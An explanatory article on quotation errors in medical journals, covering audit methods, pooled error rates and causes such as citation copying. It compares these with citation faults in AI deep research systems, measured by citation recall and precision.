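# Quotation errors and citation distortion in medicine, and what they show about AI research reports

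## What is a quotation error, and how does an AI research system cite its sources?

A quotation error occurs when a cited source does not support the statement it is cited for. The term comes from medical publishing, where "quotation" covers paraphrase as well as word-for-word copying. Since the 1980s, auditors have measured these errors in medical journals by comparing statements with their cited sources. AI systems now write long reports with citations, and researchers who audit these reports in much the same way find some of the same faults. Determining whether the medical findings explain the AI failures, or whether the two only look alike, requires careful definitions.

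In 1985 de Lacey, Record and Wade published an early audit of this kind in the *British Medical Journal*. One paper they checked referred to "42 patients", but its source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives this as an example of a small error. An audit checks claim-source pairs, each made up of a statement and the source it cites.

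If the paper had given both numbers correctly but printed the wrong page or misspelled an author's name, that would be a bibliographic error, a mistake in the details of a reference. Such an error makes the source harder to find but doesn't affect whether the source supports the claim. Medical auditors often call this a "citation error", which can be confusing because AI researchers use nearly the same words for missing or unsupporting citations.

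De Lacey and colleagues also found far worse mismatches between statements and their sources. One statement was that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, but the sources did not mention the syndrome. This is a major error because the sources do not support the claim in any way. The error about the 42 patients is minor because, despite the factual slip, the claim is still broadly supported.

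*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) re-sorted the data from 15 audits and counted an error as major if the source failed to substantiate the claim, was unrelated to it or contradicted it. In one example, a paper stated that blood levels in its human subjects were below those usually associated with poor kidney function. It cited a study of rats that had been poisoned with lead when young and still had kidney trouble after their blood lead had fallen to normal.

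The line between major and minor errors is less clear. Mogull's examples of minor errors include a paper that claimed there was no link between serum retinol (vitamin A in the blood) and later cancer, citing a source that covered only breast cancer. It is hard to see why this error is minor, since the claim extends to every cancer. Auditors also have trouble agreeing on minor errors. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, found only one audit that measured agreement on them separately. Its raters reached a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

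Secondary quotation means citing a paper that only reports someone else's finding, such as a review article, instead of the paper that made it. Many auditors count this as an error even when the review repeats the finding accurately. Baethge and Jergas give three reasons for doing so: readers who follow the reference do not find the claim in its original form, the review's authors get credit that belongs to the people who produced the data, and secondary quotations have high error rates. Of Mogull's 15 audits, four counted secondary quotations as errors, four reported them separately and seven did not report them. Any overall error rate for medicine, such as Baethge and Jergas's figure of one in six, depends partly on whether secondary quotations are counted as errors.

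### From a web search to a cited sentence

A deep research system is an AI system that searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. It usually consists of several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, tools and task. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) breaks down three leading open-source systems into their parts and finds the same basic roles in all of them.

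A search engine first retrieves pages. A searcher then shortens the material, either by copying passages word for word, called snippets, or by writing a short summary. A researcher agent turns the snippets and summaries into prose notes that cite the web pages. Finally, an orchestrator combines the notes into the report that the user reads, and it has to carry the citations over from the notes.

In one example from AI-Q, a system by the chipmaker Nvidia, a researcher agent had a letter that Warren Buffett wrote in 1992 to the shareholders of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. The agent's note repeated his statement that the company would keep most of its major holdings regardless of their market price, and gave the letter's web address. The orchestrator reworded the sentence for the final report and dropped the address. The new sentence was faithful to the note, but readers had no source to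 check it against.

Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. Each agent works from what the previous one passed on, so the component that writes the final sentence usually has notes about a source rather than the full page. An author who cites a paper after reading only a colleague's summary is in a similar position. Whatever each component's error rate, this design gives a citation several chances to be lost or placed beside the wrong sentence.

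Some systems instead add citations as a last step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, written when Claude Opus 4 was the company's lead research model, describes a lead agent that sends out subagents to search in parallel. The subagents return summaries of what they find, and the lead agent decides whether to search further. Once the research is done, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the documents and the report and picks where citations belong.

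A citation's meaning depends on whether it is attached before or after the sentence is written. In AI-Q, a citation that stays with the information through to the final report records where that information came from. A citation added afterwards records that some passage matches the finished sentence, which may have come from somewhere else. If no passage matches, someone has to rewrite or delete the sentence, because adding a citation can't fix it.

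### Citation recall and citation precision

An audit of an AI report needs a definition of "support". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting "According to the source" in front of a sentence and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. In the paper's example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album to November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when the album was released" passes because the reader can work out his age, even though the paragraph doesn't state it. "According to the source, there were 42 patients" fails. The test allows only yes or no, so a minor error fails along with a major one.

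Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this test to define two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that their cited sources do support. Citation precision is the share of citations given that support the statement they accompany. Take a report of ten sentences, all of them about the outside world and so all in need of a source:

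| Sentences | Citations per sentence | What each source supports | Supported sentences | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | one | the whole sentence | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | two | half of the sentence | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 7 | one | nothing in the sentence | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 8 to 10 | none | | 0 of 3 | |
| All ten | | | 6 of 10: recall 60% | 7 of 8: precision 87.5% |

Suppose sentence 6 states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do. Liu and colleagues did not want to penalize a system for combining sources, so they give credit for a partly supporting citation if the sources jointly cover the statement and no single one does so alone. Precision is (F + P) / N, where F is the number of fully supporting citations, P the number of partly supporting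 ones that earn this credit, and N the number of all citations. Here that is (5 + 2) / 8.

Either number is easy to inflate by itself. A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, but its precision would be very low. If it instead cited a source for one easily supported sentence and left the other nine uncited, it would have perfect precision and a recall of 10%. Liu and colleagues combine the two numbers in a harmonic mean, called F1, which is about 71% for the ten sentences above.

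A medical audit of the same report would start from the citations, so the auditor would check eight claim-source pairs and would not check sentences 8 to 10. Baethge and Jergas note that no study in their review looked for missing citations. The closest AI counterpart to a medical quotation error rate is therefore the shortfall in precision, which here is one citation in eight. Comparing the AI report's 60% recall with a medical error rate would make the report look much worse than a like-for-like comparison does.

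Secondary quotation causes the opposite mismatch. A sentence that cites a review article passes the "According to" test if the review contains the claim. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025), an assessment of Google's and OpenAI's deep research tools on academic surveys, found that both relied mostly on survey papers and summaries rather than the original work. Many medical auditors would count this as a fault, but recall and precision do not measure it.

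Even recall varies between audits because auditors disagree about which sentences need a source. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". Hirsch and colleagues exempt introductions, transitions, summaries and conclusions that follow from earlier sentences.

Checking thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so many recent audits use a model judge, a language model that decides whether a source supports a statement. It receives the statement, the source text and instructions, then returns a verdict such as full, partial or no support. Verdicts depend partly on how the instructions define each label. Liu and colleagues, who used human raters, reserved "full support" for sources that cover all of the information in a statement. Hirsch and colleagues told their judge, GPT-5 mini, that covering most of the information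 was enough. Under this looser definition, a long sentence with one wrong number could pass, and so might the claim about the 42 patients. Researchers usually compare a sample of verdicts with human ones. Hirsch and colleagues did so for 50 sentences, and their automated method chose the same label as the human annotators for 76% of them.

### Missing, unsupporting and mistaken sources

F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned, in a passage Mogull quotes, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". People still treat these faults as one, often calling them all "hallucination", though finding them takes different kinds of work.

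An imaginary source is a fabricated reference to a work or web address that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates such failures of existence from failures of faithfulness, where a real source does not support the content. An auditor can test existence without reading the source, by searching for its title or opening the link. But a failed link does not prove that a source was fabricated, because the page may have existed earlier or may be temporarily unavailable. The link check that Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran in *Cited but Not Verified* also failed pages that had timed out, blocked access or disappeared since the research. Medical error rates contain almost nothing on fabricated references, because Jergas and Baethge excluded references that auditors could not trace.

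A quotation error in the strict sense is a citation to a real source that does not support the claim. Finding one requires reading the source, because the page is often about the right subject and a glance can mislead. Onweller and colleagues therefore scored relevance and factual support separately. For the leading commercial models they tested, more than 80% of citations led to a relevant page, but the share that passed the factual check ranged from 39% to 77%.

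A claim that fails the check may still be true. In one case that Hirsch and colleagues traced, an AI-Q researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited supports the $1 billion figure. The agent took the percentage from other documents, including a LinkedIn post, and did not cite them. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public AI search and research tools, found that models often cite an irrelevant source even when a supporting one exists.

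In the remaining case, the source supports the claim but is itself wrong. Suppose the doctors who reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients had miscounted and really treated 41 patients. A later paper that gave the figure as 40 would quote them correctly and repeat their mistake. Baethge and Jergas point out that an invalid source compromises even a correct quotation. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of sources out of their test. A report can therefore have perfect recall and precision and still be full of false statements, and only evidence from outside the source cited for a statement would reveal that it is false.

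Medicine's experience is mainly relevant to quotation errors in the strict sense, and even there, similar errors in human and AI writing may have different causes. Drawing on their experience as authors, reviewers and editors, Baethge and Jergas blame some human errors on time pressure and misreading, and suspect that others arise when authors revise a manuscript without updating its references. An orchestrator makes a similar mistake when it rewords a note and loses its citation. If most AI errors have causes like these, the checks that helped journals should also help AI developers, but editors' experience with careless authors will be a poor guide if most errors come from models producing statements with no basis in anything they retrieved. Baethge and Jergas also warn that AI that relies on the published literature may repeat the misquotations already in it.

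## How often do medical papers misstate their sources?

About one quotation in six in medical papers is wrong in some way, and about one in twelve has no support at all in its source, according to the largest review of the evidence, a 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas. Earlier reviews drew on many of the same audits but put the overall error rate at one in four or one in seven. Most of that disagreement comes from how the reviewers counted.

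### How an audit works

The "42 patients" example comes from an audit by de Lacey, Record and Wade (1985), *How accurate are quotations and references in medical journals?* It covered the first 1984 issue of six journals. Three were general (the *British Medical Journal*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*), two were specialist and one ran many review articles. The team numbered every passage that quoted, summarized or referred to someone else's work, and drew 50 from each journal at random. One of the team's two doctors compared each sampled passage with its source. The team had foreign papers translated and sent highly specialized or statistical material to experts.

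They graded each quotation as correct, trivially wrong, slightly misleading or seriously misleading. Of the 300 quotations, 45 (15%) contained an error, and 12% were misleading to some degree. One author wrote that blood flow to the placenta "is maintained" after the drug hydralazine. In the source, flow rose after 10 mg, but after 20 mg it fell once blood pressure had dropped below a critical level. The team could not verify another 21 references but left them in the total, so they thought 15% was probably too low. Without those 21, the rate is 16%.

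Most later auditors have started from the reference list instead of the text. In *Quotation Errors in High-Impact-Factor Orthopaedic and Sports Medicine Journals*, Gazendam, Cohen and colleagues took 50 articles published in 2019 from each of five journals, picked one reference at random from each article, and checked the first place the article cited it. Two raters judged the first 20 citations independently and then divided up the rest. They found errors in 34 of the 250 citations, or 13.6%. In 24 of these, the source only partly supported the claim, and in seven it did not support it at all. The other three claims described what the citing authors had done in their own study, so no source could have supported them.

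Checking citations is slow. Times Higher Education reported that two researchers needed two months to check 500 citations in general science journals. One citation was to an old 1,000-page medical textbook and gave no page number, though the researchers eventually found the claim.

Since so much depends on judgement, many audits use two raters and report how often they agree. Suppose that each rater marks 20 of 100 quotations as wrong, and that they give the same verdict on 90 of them. That sounds impressive, but two people who each marked 20 at random would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa, the agreement score, corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters cover:

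(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

In Baethge and Jergas's review, the average kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 0.73, which is good by the usual standards. But only seven of the 46 audits they reviewed reported a kappa. The highest, 0.96, comes from Gazendam and colleagues and is based on the 20 citations that both raters judged. At that audit's overall error rate, 20 citations would contain about three errors.

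### From one in four to one in six

In 2015, Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 audits and estimated that 25.4% of references had a quotation error. In 2017, Mogull reanalysed 15 of those audits and estimated 14.5%. The 2025 update of the 2015 review added 18 audits and estimated 16.9%.

| Source | Year | Audits | What the errors are divided by | Total errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Lacey and colleagues | 1985 | 1 | quotations | 15% | 6.3% |
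| Jergas and Baethge | 2015 | 28 | mostly references | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull | 2017 | 15 | quotations, estimated for 10 audits | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas | 2025 | 46 | quotations, estimated for 22 audits | 16.9% | 8.0% |

The 2025 review also gives 7.8% for minor errors and 5.3% for secondary quotations. These figures do not add up to the total, partly because each comes from a different set of audits, and only 18 of the 46 audits reported secondary quotations. Mogull's total is lower partly because he left out secondary quotations wherever the data allowed, but mainly because the two totals use different denominators.

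An article can cite the same reference many times, and Mogull mentions one that an article cited 13 times. Suppose an auditor draws 40 references, checks every passage that cites them and finds ten errors. Many audits would divide ten by 40 and report an error rate of 25%, but the auditor checked more than 40 passages. In the audits that gave the numbers of both references and quotations, Baethge and Jergas found an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. At that average, 40 references would mean about 62 quotations, and the error rate would be 16%.

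The same thing happens with real data. The 15 audits that Mogull reanalysed found 804 errors in 3,337 references, or 24 per 100 references, which is close to the 2015 estimate. As a share of the estimated 5,535 quotations, the error rate is 14.5%. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 estimate with the new method, the 28 original audits came to 17.0%, and adding the 18 newer ones lowered the figure to 16.9%. Nearly all of the fall from 25.4% to 16.9% therefore comes from the change in counting and isn't evidence that medical writing has improved.

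Researchers still cite the older figure. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of citation errors in scientific papers, gives 25.4% as the total error rate. It credits the number to Jergas and Baethge's "manual verification", which an auditor might well mark as a minor error, because they pooled other people's audits. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who audited papers for fabricated references and wrote that "approximately one in four references" in medical articles contains errors. One in four is defensible as a count of errors per reference, but not as the chance that a given quotation is wrong.

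### Why one in six may be too low

For 22 of the 46 audits they analyzed, Baethge and Jergas did not know how many quotations the auditors had checked, so they estimated it from the number of references. Those 22 audits have an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and Baethge and Jergas take it as a sign that their method is conservative.

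Multiplying the number of references by 1.56 to get the number of quotations is correct only if the auditors checked every quotation of each reference. Gazendam and colleagues checked one quotation per reference, so their 250 references already equal 250 quotations. Multiplying that number by 1.56 would wrongly lower their error rate from 13.6% to 8.7%.

Four of the audits in Mogull's tables counted their quotations, and together they found 331 errors in 1,470, or 22.5%. Mogull estimated the number of quotations for ten others, which gives them a combined error rate of 11.5%. If those ten had checked only one quotation per reference, their rate would be 19.0% and most of the gap would disappear. But four of them recorded only the worst error for each reference, one recorded the mildest, one looked at the first quotation, and four did not explain their method.

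Mogull thinks these habits make his estimate slightly too high, but that seems wrong for the total error rate. If the denominator includes every quotation, recording at most one error per reference can only lower that rate. Recording only the worst error would, however, inflate the share of major errors.

Part of the gap may still be real. One of the four audits that counted quotations, in children's orthopaedics, found errors in 34% of them, while the rate for the other three is 18%. The multiplier is also rough, ranging from 1.37 to 1.99 in the four audits that Mogull used. *Inaccurate Citations Are Prevalent Within Orthopaedic Sports Medicine Literature* (Homeier, Adams and colleagues, 2024) checked 1,082 citations to 769 references, or 1.41 per reference. Across Mogull's range, the ten errors in the example above could mean an error rate from 13% to 18%.

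The absence of unpublished audits does not seem to have inflated the estimated error rate either. When Baethge and Jergas used a standard statistical method to fill in studies that might be missing, their estimate rose to 18.7%. An average between 17% and 22% fits all this evidence better than a lower one.

### Differences between journals, fields and decades

The average is a poor guide to any particular journal. Baethge and Jergas give a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%, which is the plausible range for the average. Their 95% prediction interval, where a new audit's result would be expected to fall, is 5% to 46%, so an unfamiliar journal could have anywhere from one wrong quotation in twenty to nearly one in two.

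The type of medicine explains almost none of this spread. Surgical, non-surgical and mixed fields have similar total error rates (p = 0.90). Minor error rates are 5.0% in surgical fields and 13.0% in non-surgical ones, but auditors may agree so poorly on minor errors that the difference could come from their judgments rather than from the papers.

The choice of journals within a field seems to matter more. Mogull compares two orthopaedic audits, from 2007–8 and 2009, that found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. The rates were much closer for the two journals in both samples, at 22.8% and 20.0% for the American edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and 15.8% and 16.2% for the British edition. The overall difference may therefore come mostly from the journals that the audits did not share. This is also mild evidence that separate teams of auditors can get similar results when they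 check the same journals.

A journal's prestige is a poor guide to how accurately its papers cite their sources. Journals with higher impact factors (the average number of citations their recent articles receive) have slightly fewer quotation errors, but the correlation is −0.25, so impact factor accounts for only about 6% of the variation in error rates (Baethge and Jergas give 7.5%). Gazendam and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates among the five journals they studied, although the highest impact factor was more than twice the lowest. Papers with long reference lists don't seem to have higher error rates either. Fourteen audits found no link between the number of references and the error rate, and two found a link.

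Error rates also show no sign of falling over time. The audits cover quotations published from 1984 to 2022, and the trend line is almost flat. Baethge and Jergas conclude that error rates have "remained constant", which is a little stronger than their data allow. Starting from 17%, the confidence interval around the trend allows for a fall to about 13% or a rise to 20% over ten years. Audits from different years also covered different journals. Still, the audits rule out a dramatic improvement, despite decades of advice to authors and editors. Because almost all of the quotations predate AI writing tools, Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be one of the last to be largely unaffected by AI.

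### Are the auditors too strict?

A statement about a source can be accurate and still mislead. In one case from de Lacey and colleagues, a paper reported that mortality had fallen to 8% in a group of liver abscess patients treated with antibiotics and adequate drainage. The auditors conceded that this was not inaccurate, but they marked it as misleading because the 8% applied only to patients with a single abscess. Among those who had the same treatment for several abscesses, 71% died. The auditors were surely right to mark the statement, even if doing so might look pedantic, since a doctor who relied on it could badly misjudge a patient's chances.

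Auditors' rules are often lenient. For example, a sentence stating that psychiatrists have long debated some question strictly needs a source that documents the long debate. Jergas and Baethge say they accepted such a sentence in an earlier audit if its references were merely examples of the debate, and they judged that most other auditors did the same. Gazendam and colleagues were lenient when a paper cited several sources together for one claim. They passed a source that supported only part of the claim if the others covered the rest. Under this rule, 90.5% of citations in such groups were fully supported, compared with 81.4% of single citations.

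More careful audits have not found fewer errors, so careless auditing probably doesn't explain the high rates. In the 2015 review, the 14 audits that sampled at random and used at least two independent raters found a higher error rate than the others, 29.9% against 21.5%. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and the larger 2025 review found no clear link between an audit's quality and its error rate.

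Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, because both may be too strict in the same way. The person who wrote the cited paper is a more independent judge, who may be touchy about the work but knows its findings best. In *How accurate are citations of frequently cited papers in biomedical literature?*, the cited papers' first authors helped verify the citations. In its two samples, 11% and 15% of the citing articles contained at least one inaccurate citation. These are shares of articles rather than quotations, so they can't be compared directly with the 17%.

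Even if we accept the objection that minor errors and secondary quotations are pedantry, and count only major errors, the pooled rate is 8.0%, with a confidence interval of 6.4% to 10.0%. At that rate, an article with 40 references and 62 quotations would contain about five claims that their sources do not support. The objection is stronger for individual audits. In the prestigious journals that Gazendam and colleagues checked, only 2.8% of citations were wholly unsupported, or 4% including the three citations that no source could have supported.

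### Do the errors matter to the papers that contain them?

A wrong quotation in a passing remark does less harm than one the argument depends on. de Lacey and colleagues did not record which kind each error was, and few auditors since have tried to. Baethge and Jergas cite one exception, a 2020 study by Baethge of quotations to articles from German-language psychiatry journals. It rated 21% of the wrong quotations as highly important to the message of the citing paper, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible. Quotations as a whole had almost the same spread of importance, so the errors were not concentrated in unimportant quotations.

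This is a single small study, and correcting an error in an important quotation would not necessarily overturn the paper's conclusion. A trial report can misquote three earlier trials in its introduction and still present its own results correctly. Forty years of audits have shown that misquotation is common, but Baethge and Jergas write that there is little firm evidence on its consequences.

### What the audits leave out

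Most auditors have looked at original research articles, and few have checked reviews or editorials. The limited evidence does not suggest a large difference in error rates. In the 1985 audit, the journal with many review articles had an error rate of 18%, against 14.4% for the other five, but its sample was only 50 quotations, so the gap amounts to about two errors. Half of the articles that Gazendam and colleagues sampled were reviews or commentaries, and they detected no difference by article type. An error in a review may spread further, though, because other authors often cite reviews in place of the original studies.

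The audits also cannot detect citation bias, the habit of citing supportive studies more often than studies that weaken a claim. Suppose ten trials have tested a drug and four found a benefit. An author who cites only those four, and describes each accurately, has misled the reader without making a quotation error. Baethge and Jergas explicitly exclude selective citation from their review, along with claims that should have had a citation but don't.

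The pooled rates exclude audits that follow a single paper through the literature. Jergas and Baethge found three of these and reported them separately, because an auditor may have picked the paper after noticing that people misquoted it. Of 150 references to one article on hand surgery, 53 contained major errors and another 23 contained minor ones. Only 13 of 32 references to a 1973 anaesthesia paper agreed with it completely. Errors were much less common in references to a primary care article, at 14 of 121. An average over randomly chosen quotations doesn't show that half of the references to a particular paper may be wrong.

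## Why do authors misstate the papers they cite?

An auditor who finds a quotation error can see that two texts disagree but not why. The author may have misread the source, relied on its abstract, copied someone else's account of it or moved a reference during revision, and these mistakes can all look the same in print. Researchers have therefore had to infer the causes from indirect evidence, such as repeated misprints, surveys of authors and case studies of widely cited papers. The evidence is strongest for errors that arise when authors rely on something other than the full paper. It is much weaker for honest slips, which may also be common.

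### Repeated misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!* (2003), looked for signs of copying in reference lists. Their main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page number or year, but there were only 45 different misprints. The most common one, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times.

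It would be a remarkable coincidence if 78 authors had each made the same typing mistake, so most of them probably copied the reference, directly or through other papers, from whoever made the mistake first. In total, 151 of the 196 citations repeated an earlier misprint, and Simkin and Roychowdhury count all of these as copied. They give the other 45 the benefit of the doubt and assume that their authors consulted the original. The share of citing authors who consulted the original, R, is then the number of distinct misprints, D, divided by the total number of misprints, T:

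R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 = 0.23

This calculation leaves out the new typing mistakes that authors can make while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, show that these barely matter. The 45 misprints were copied 151 times, including copies of copies, an average of 151 / 45 = 3.36 copies each. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so they should copy correct references about as often. There would then be 3.36 copied citations for every one taken from the original, so those taken from the original would make up 1 / (1 + 3.36) = 0.23 of the total, the same answer as before.

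Other corrections move the estimate for this paper somewhat further:

| Assumption or method | Share who consulted the original |
|---|---|
| Distinct misprints divided by all misprints | 23% |
| Copiers also add new misprints | 22% |
| As above, but misprints take time to build up | 17% |
| Computer simulation of the copying process | 15% |
| Simple ratio, without repeats by papers that share an author | 29% |

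In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the method to twelve well-known physics papers. The estimates for single papers ranged from about 10% to 58%, but the differences could be due to chance. If all twelve papers share one value, the best estimate is 18%, with a 95% probability that the true value is below 34%. They conclude that authors copy 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

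The argument depends on coincidences being rare, and the first paper gets their probability wrong. It puts the chance of accidentally repeating someone's misprint at 1 in 10,000, for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit, but there are only 36 ways to get one digit of four wrong. The conclusion still holds, because Simkin and Roychowdhury later counted more than fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. If a particular misprint had a 1 in 50 chance, about four of the 196 citations would contain it, and 78 did. Errors in the citation database are a smaller problem. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints against the printed articles, 16 of the references were correct in print.

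A bigger limitation is that only famous papers collect enough misprints to study. Authors can copy a reference only if someone has already cited the paper, so the same model estimates that more of the people who cite an obscure paper have read it. The estimate is about four in ten for a paper with ten citations, and it averages one in three for papers in the journal *Physical Review D*. Not everyone accepted the estimate for famous papers, either. A 2003 newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity mentions a physicist who had studied citation statistics and estimated 50%.

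### Does copying a reference mean not reading the paper?

An author may know a paper well and still copy its details from a reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone who had the original had little reason to copy. They add that anyone looking for the paper through a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the misprint. These arguments are weak for an author who had read the paper years earlier and returned it to the library. In their later work, Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rigorously prove that copiers hadn't read the paper.

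Many authors also admit to copying reference details. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, surveyed 97 researchers and got 94 valid responses. Of those 94 respondents, 41.5% said they pasted ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them, though some had surely read the papers they cited.

Simkin and Roychowdhury also count someone as a "reader" if they took the reference from a trusted source, which could be a bibliographic database instead of the paper. Their 20% therefore includes some people who never opened the paper and leaves out some who read it closely. It is a reasonable estimate of how physicists assembled reference lists, but a poor estimate of how many had read what they cited.

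A wrong page number is only a bibliographic error, but authors can copy quotation errors in the same way, by taking their account of a source from another paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a small study in which Hoerman and Nowicke caught authors doing this. Cole and Cole had quoted a passage from a book by the philosopher Ortega y Gasset and introduced three distortions. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Seven papers are too few to estimate a rate, but it is hard to explain six identical sets of mistakes without copying.

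### Abstracts and second-hand accounts

In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors from the sciences and humanities about 17,154 references in their own papers. Respondents rated 54% of the references as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices, though a citation that gives background or an example can be accurate without having influenced anything. They also knew many of the references no further than the abstract.

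Authors knew the references they found while drafting the manuscript much less well than those they had found before the project began, by about one point on a five-point scale. They had found about four in ten of their references after the early period of the project, by which time they had already made many of the main decisions. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that authors at the late stage search for a paper to fill a particular gap in the argument, and so don't need to read it as carefully.

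Only about 15% of the authors invited completed the survey, and few people like to admit that they cited a paper they hardly knew, so the practice may be more common than the survey found. The survey also did not check whether the citations were accurate. An author can correctly report a trial's main result from its abstract, but errors are more likely in claims about which patients the result covers or what happened at other doses, because an abstract has little room for these details. Baethge and Jergas advise authors not to quote original articles from their abstracts, but there is no good estimate of how many errors quoting from abstracts causes.

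The survey also makes the misprint estimate harder to interpret. Authors said they had read highly cited papers more carefully than lightly cited ones. If that is true, people who copied citations are most likely to have read the famous papers, which are the ones for which Simkin and Roychowdhury could detect copying.

*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) compared citing sentences with the text of the papers they cited, using about 13 million pairs of sentences. A language model scored how closely each sentence that cited a single paper matched the result and conclusion sentences in that paper, from 1 for completely different claims to 5 for identical ones. The researchers kept only the highest score for each citing sentence, assuming that the best match was the claim its author had in mind.

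Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field and papers with free access. This fits the idea that authors describe a paper better when they know it or can easily read it. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure quotation errors. An accurate sentence can score low if it describes the source in very general terms. A strict auditor might also object to one high-scoring example, rated 4.1, in which the source reported that music and speech during pregnancy were "associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours, while the citing sentence stated that they "might prevent" traits of autism.

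To test for second-hand reading, Chen and colleagues matched about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim in the same original. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had itself cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower, a small difference on a scale from 1 to 5. They also tended to score lower when the intermediary's own description was a poor match. This could be because authors borrow each other's descriptions, or because some claims are hard to restate and everyone's version scores badly. Authors may also cite an intermediary without having used it, and an author who relied on a review article but cited only the original would count as having gone straight to the source.

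### Misreading, revision and misplaced references

Baethge and Jergas point out that some authors do read the paper and still get it wrong. Chen and colleagues found lower scores for citations across fields, which could be because unfamiliar methods and jargon are easy to misunderstand. It could equally be because authors read less of a paper from another field, so the scores can't show how common misreading is.

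Other errors may arise even when the author has understood the source. Suppose an author writes that a drug lowers blood pressure and cites a trial that found this. A co-author then adds "and prevents strokes" before the reference. The sentence now appears to cite the trial for both claims, although the trial never measured strokes. The first author, who knows the trial, may not look at the sentence again.

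Numbered references also make it easy to cite the wrong paper by accident, because "14" beside a claim looks as plausible as "15". Writers are more likely to notice the mistake when the text gives an author's name and a year. Gazendam and colleagues found three references attached to descriptions of the citing authors' own work. These look like accidents of this kind, since it is hard to see how a misreading could have led to them.

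The blood pressure trial example also shows the trouble with placing one citation after several claims. A reader can't tell whether the source covers the whole sentence or only the last part, and an auditor who assumes it covers the whole sentence will record an error that the author might dispute. Baethge and Jergas advise authors to put each reference beside its claim instead of at the end of the sentence or paragraph. They also discourage long strings of references, which can hide a source that doesn't belong.

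The evidence for all these slips is mainly editors' experience and a few suggestive examples. Nobody knows what share of the errors in medical papers these slips explain.

### A critical commentary cited as support

The Newcastle-Ottawa Scale is a set of eight items that systematic reviewers use to rate the quality of the observational studies they include. In 2010 Andreas Stang published a commentary arguing that the scale was unfit for this purpose. It ended by warning that using the scale in reviews and meta-analyses "may produce highly arbitrary results". By December 2016 the commentary had 1,250 citations.

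*Case study in major quotation errors* (Stang, Jonas and Poole, 2018) checked a random sample of 100 of the citing papers. Two did not cite the commentary and were in the sample because of database errors. One was a protocol for a review, and another was a commentary that criticized a group of reviewers for not using the scale. The other 96 were systematic reviews, and 94 of them (98%) cited the commentary as if it supported the use of the scale. One of the two exceptions also cited it in favour of the scale in the methods section, but cited it for the scale's limitations in the discussion.

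These are major errors of the plainest kind, because the source argues the opposite of the claim. Misreading is an unlikely explanation for so many of them when the commentary ends with its verdict. Stang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of the authors had not read it, and suggest three reasons why they cited it anyway:

- The scale's developers had put their material on a web page and never published a peer-reviewed paper about it, so authors who wanted a journal reference for the scale had to find something else.
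- The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to systematic reviews, had named the scale as one of the two most useful tools of its kind, although it also listed several of its weaknesses.
- The commentary had no abstract, so its entry in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, gave no sign of its conclusion apart from the title.

The title began "Critical evaluation of the Newcastle–Ottawa scale", so an author in a hurry could assume the paper was a study that had tested the scale and found it sound.

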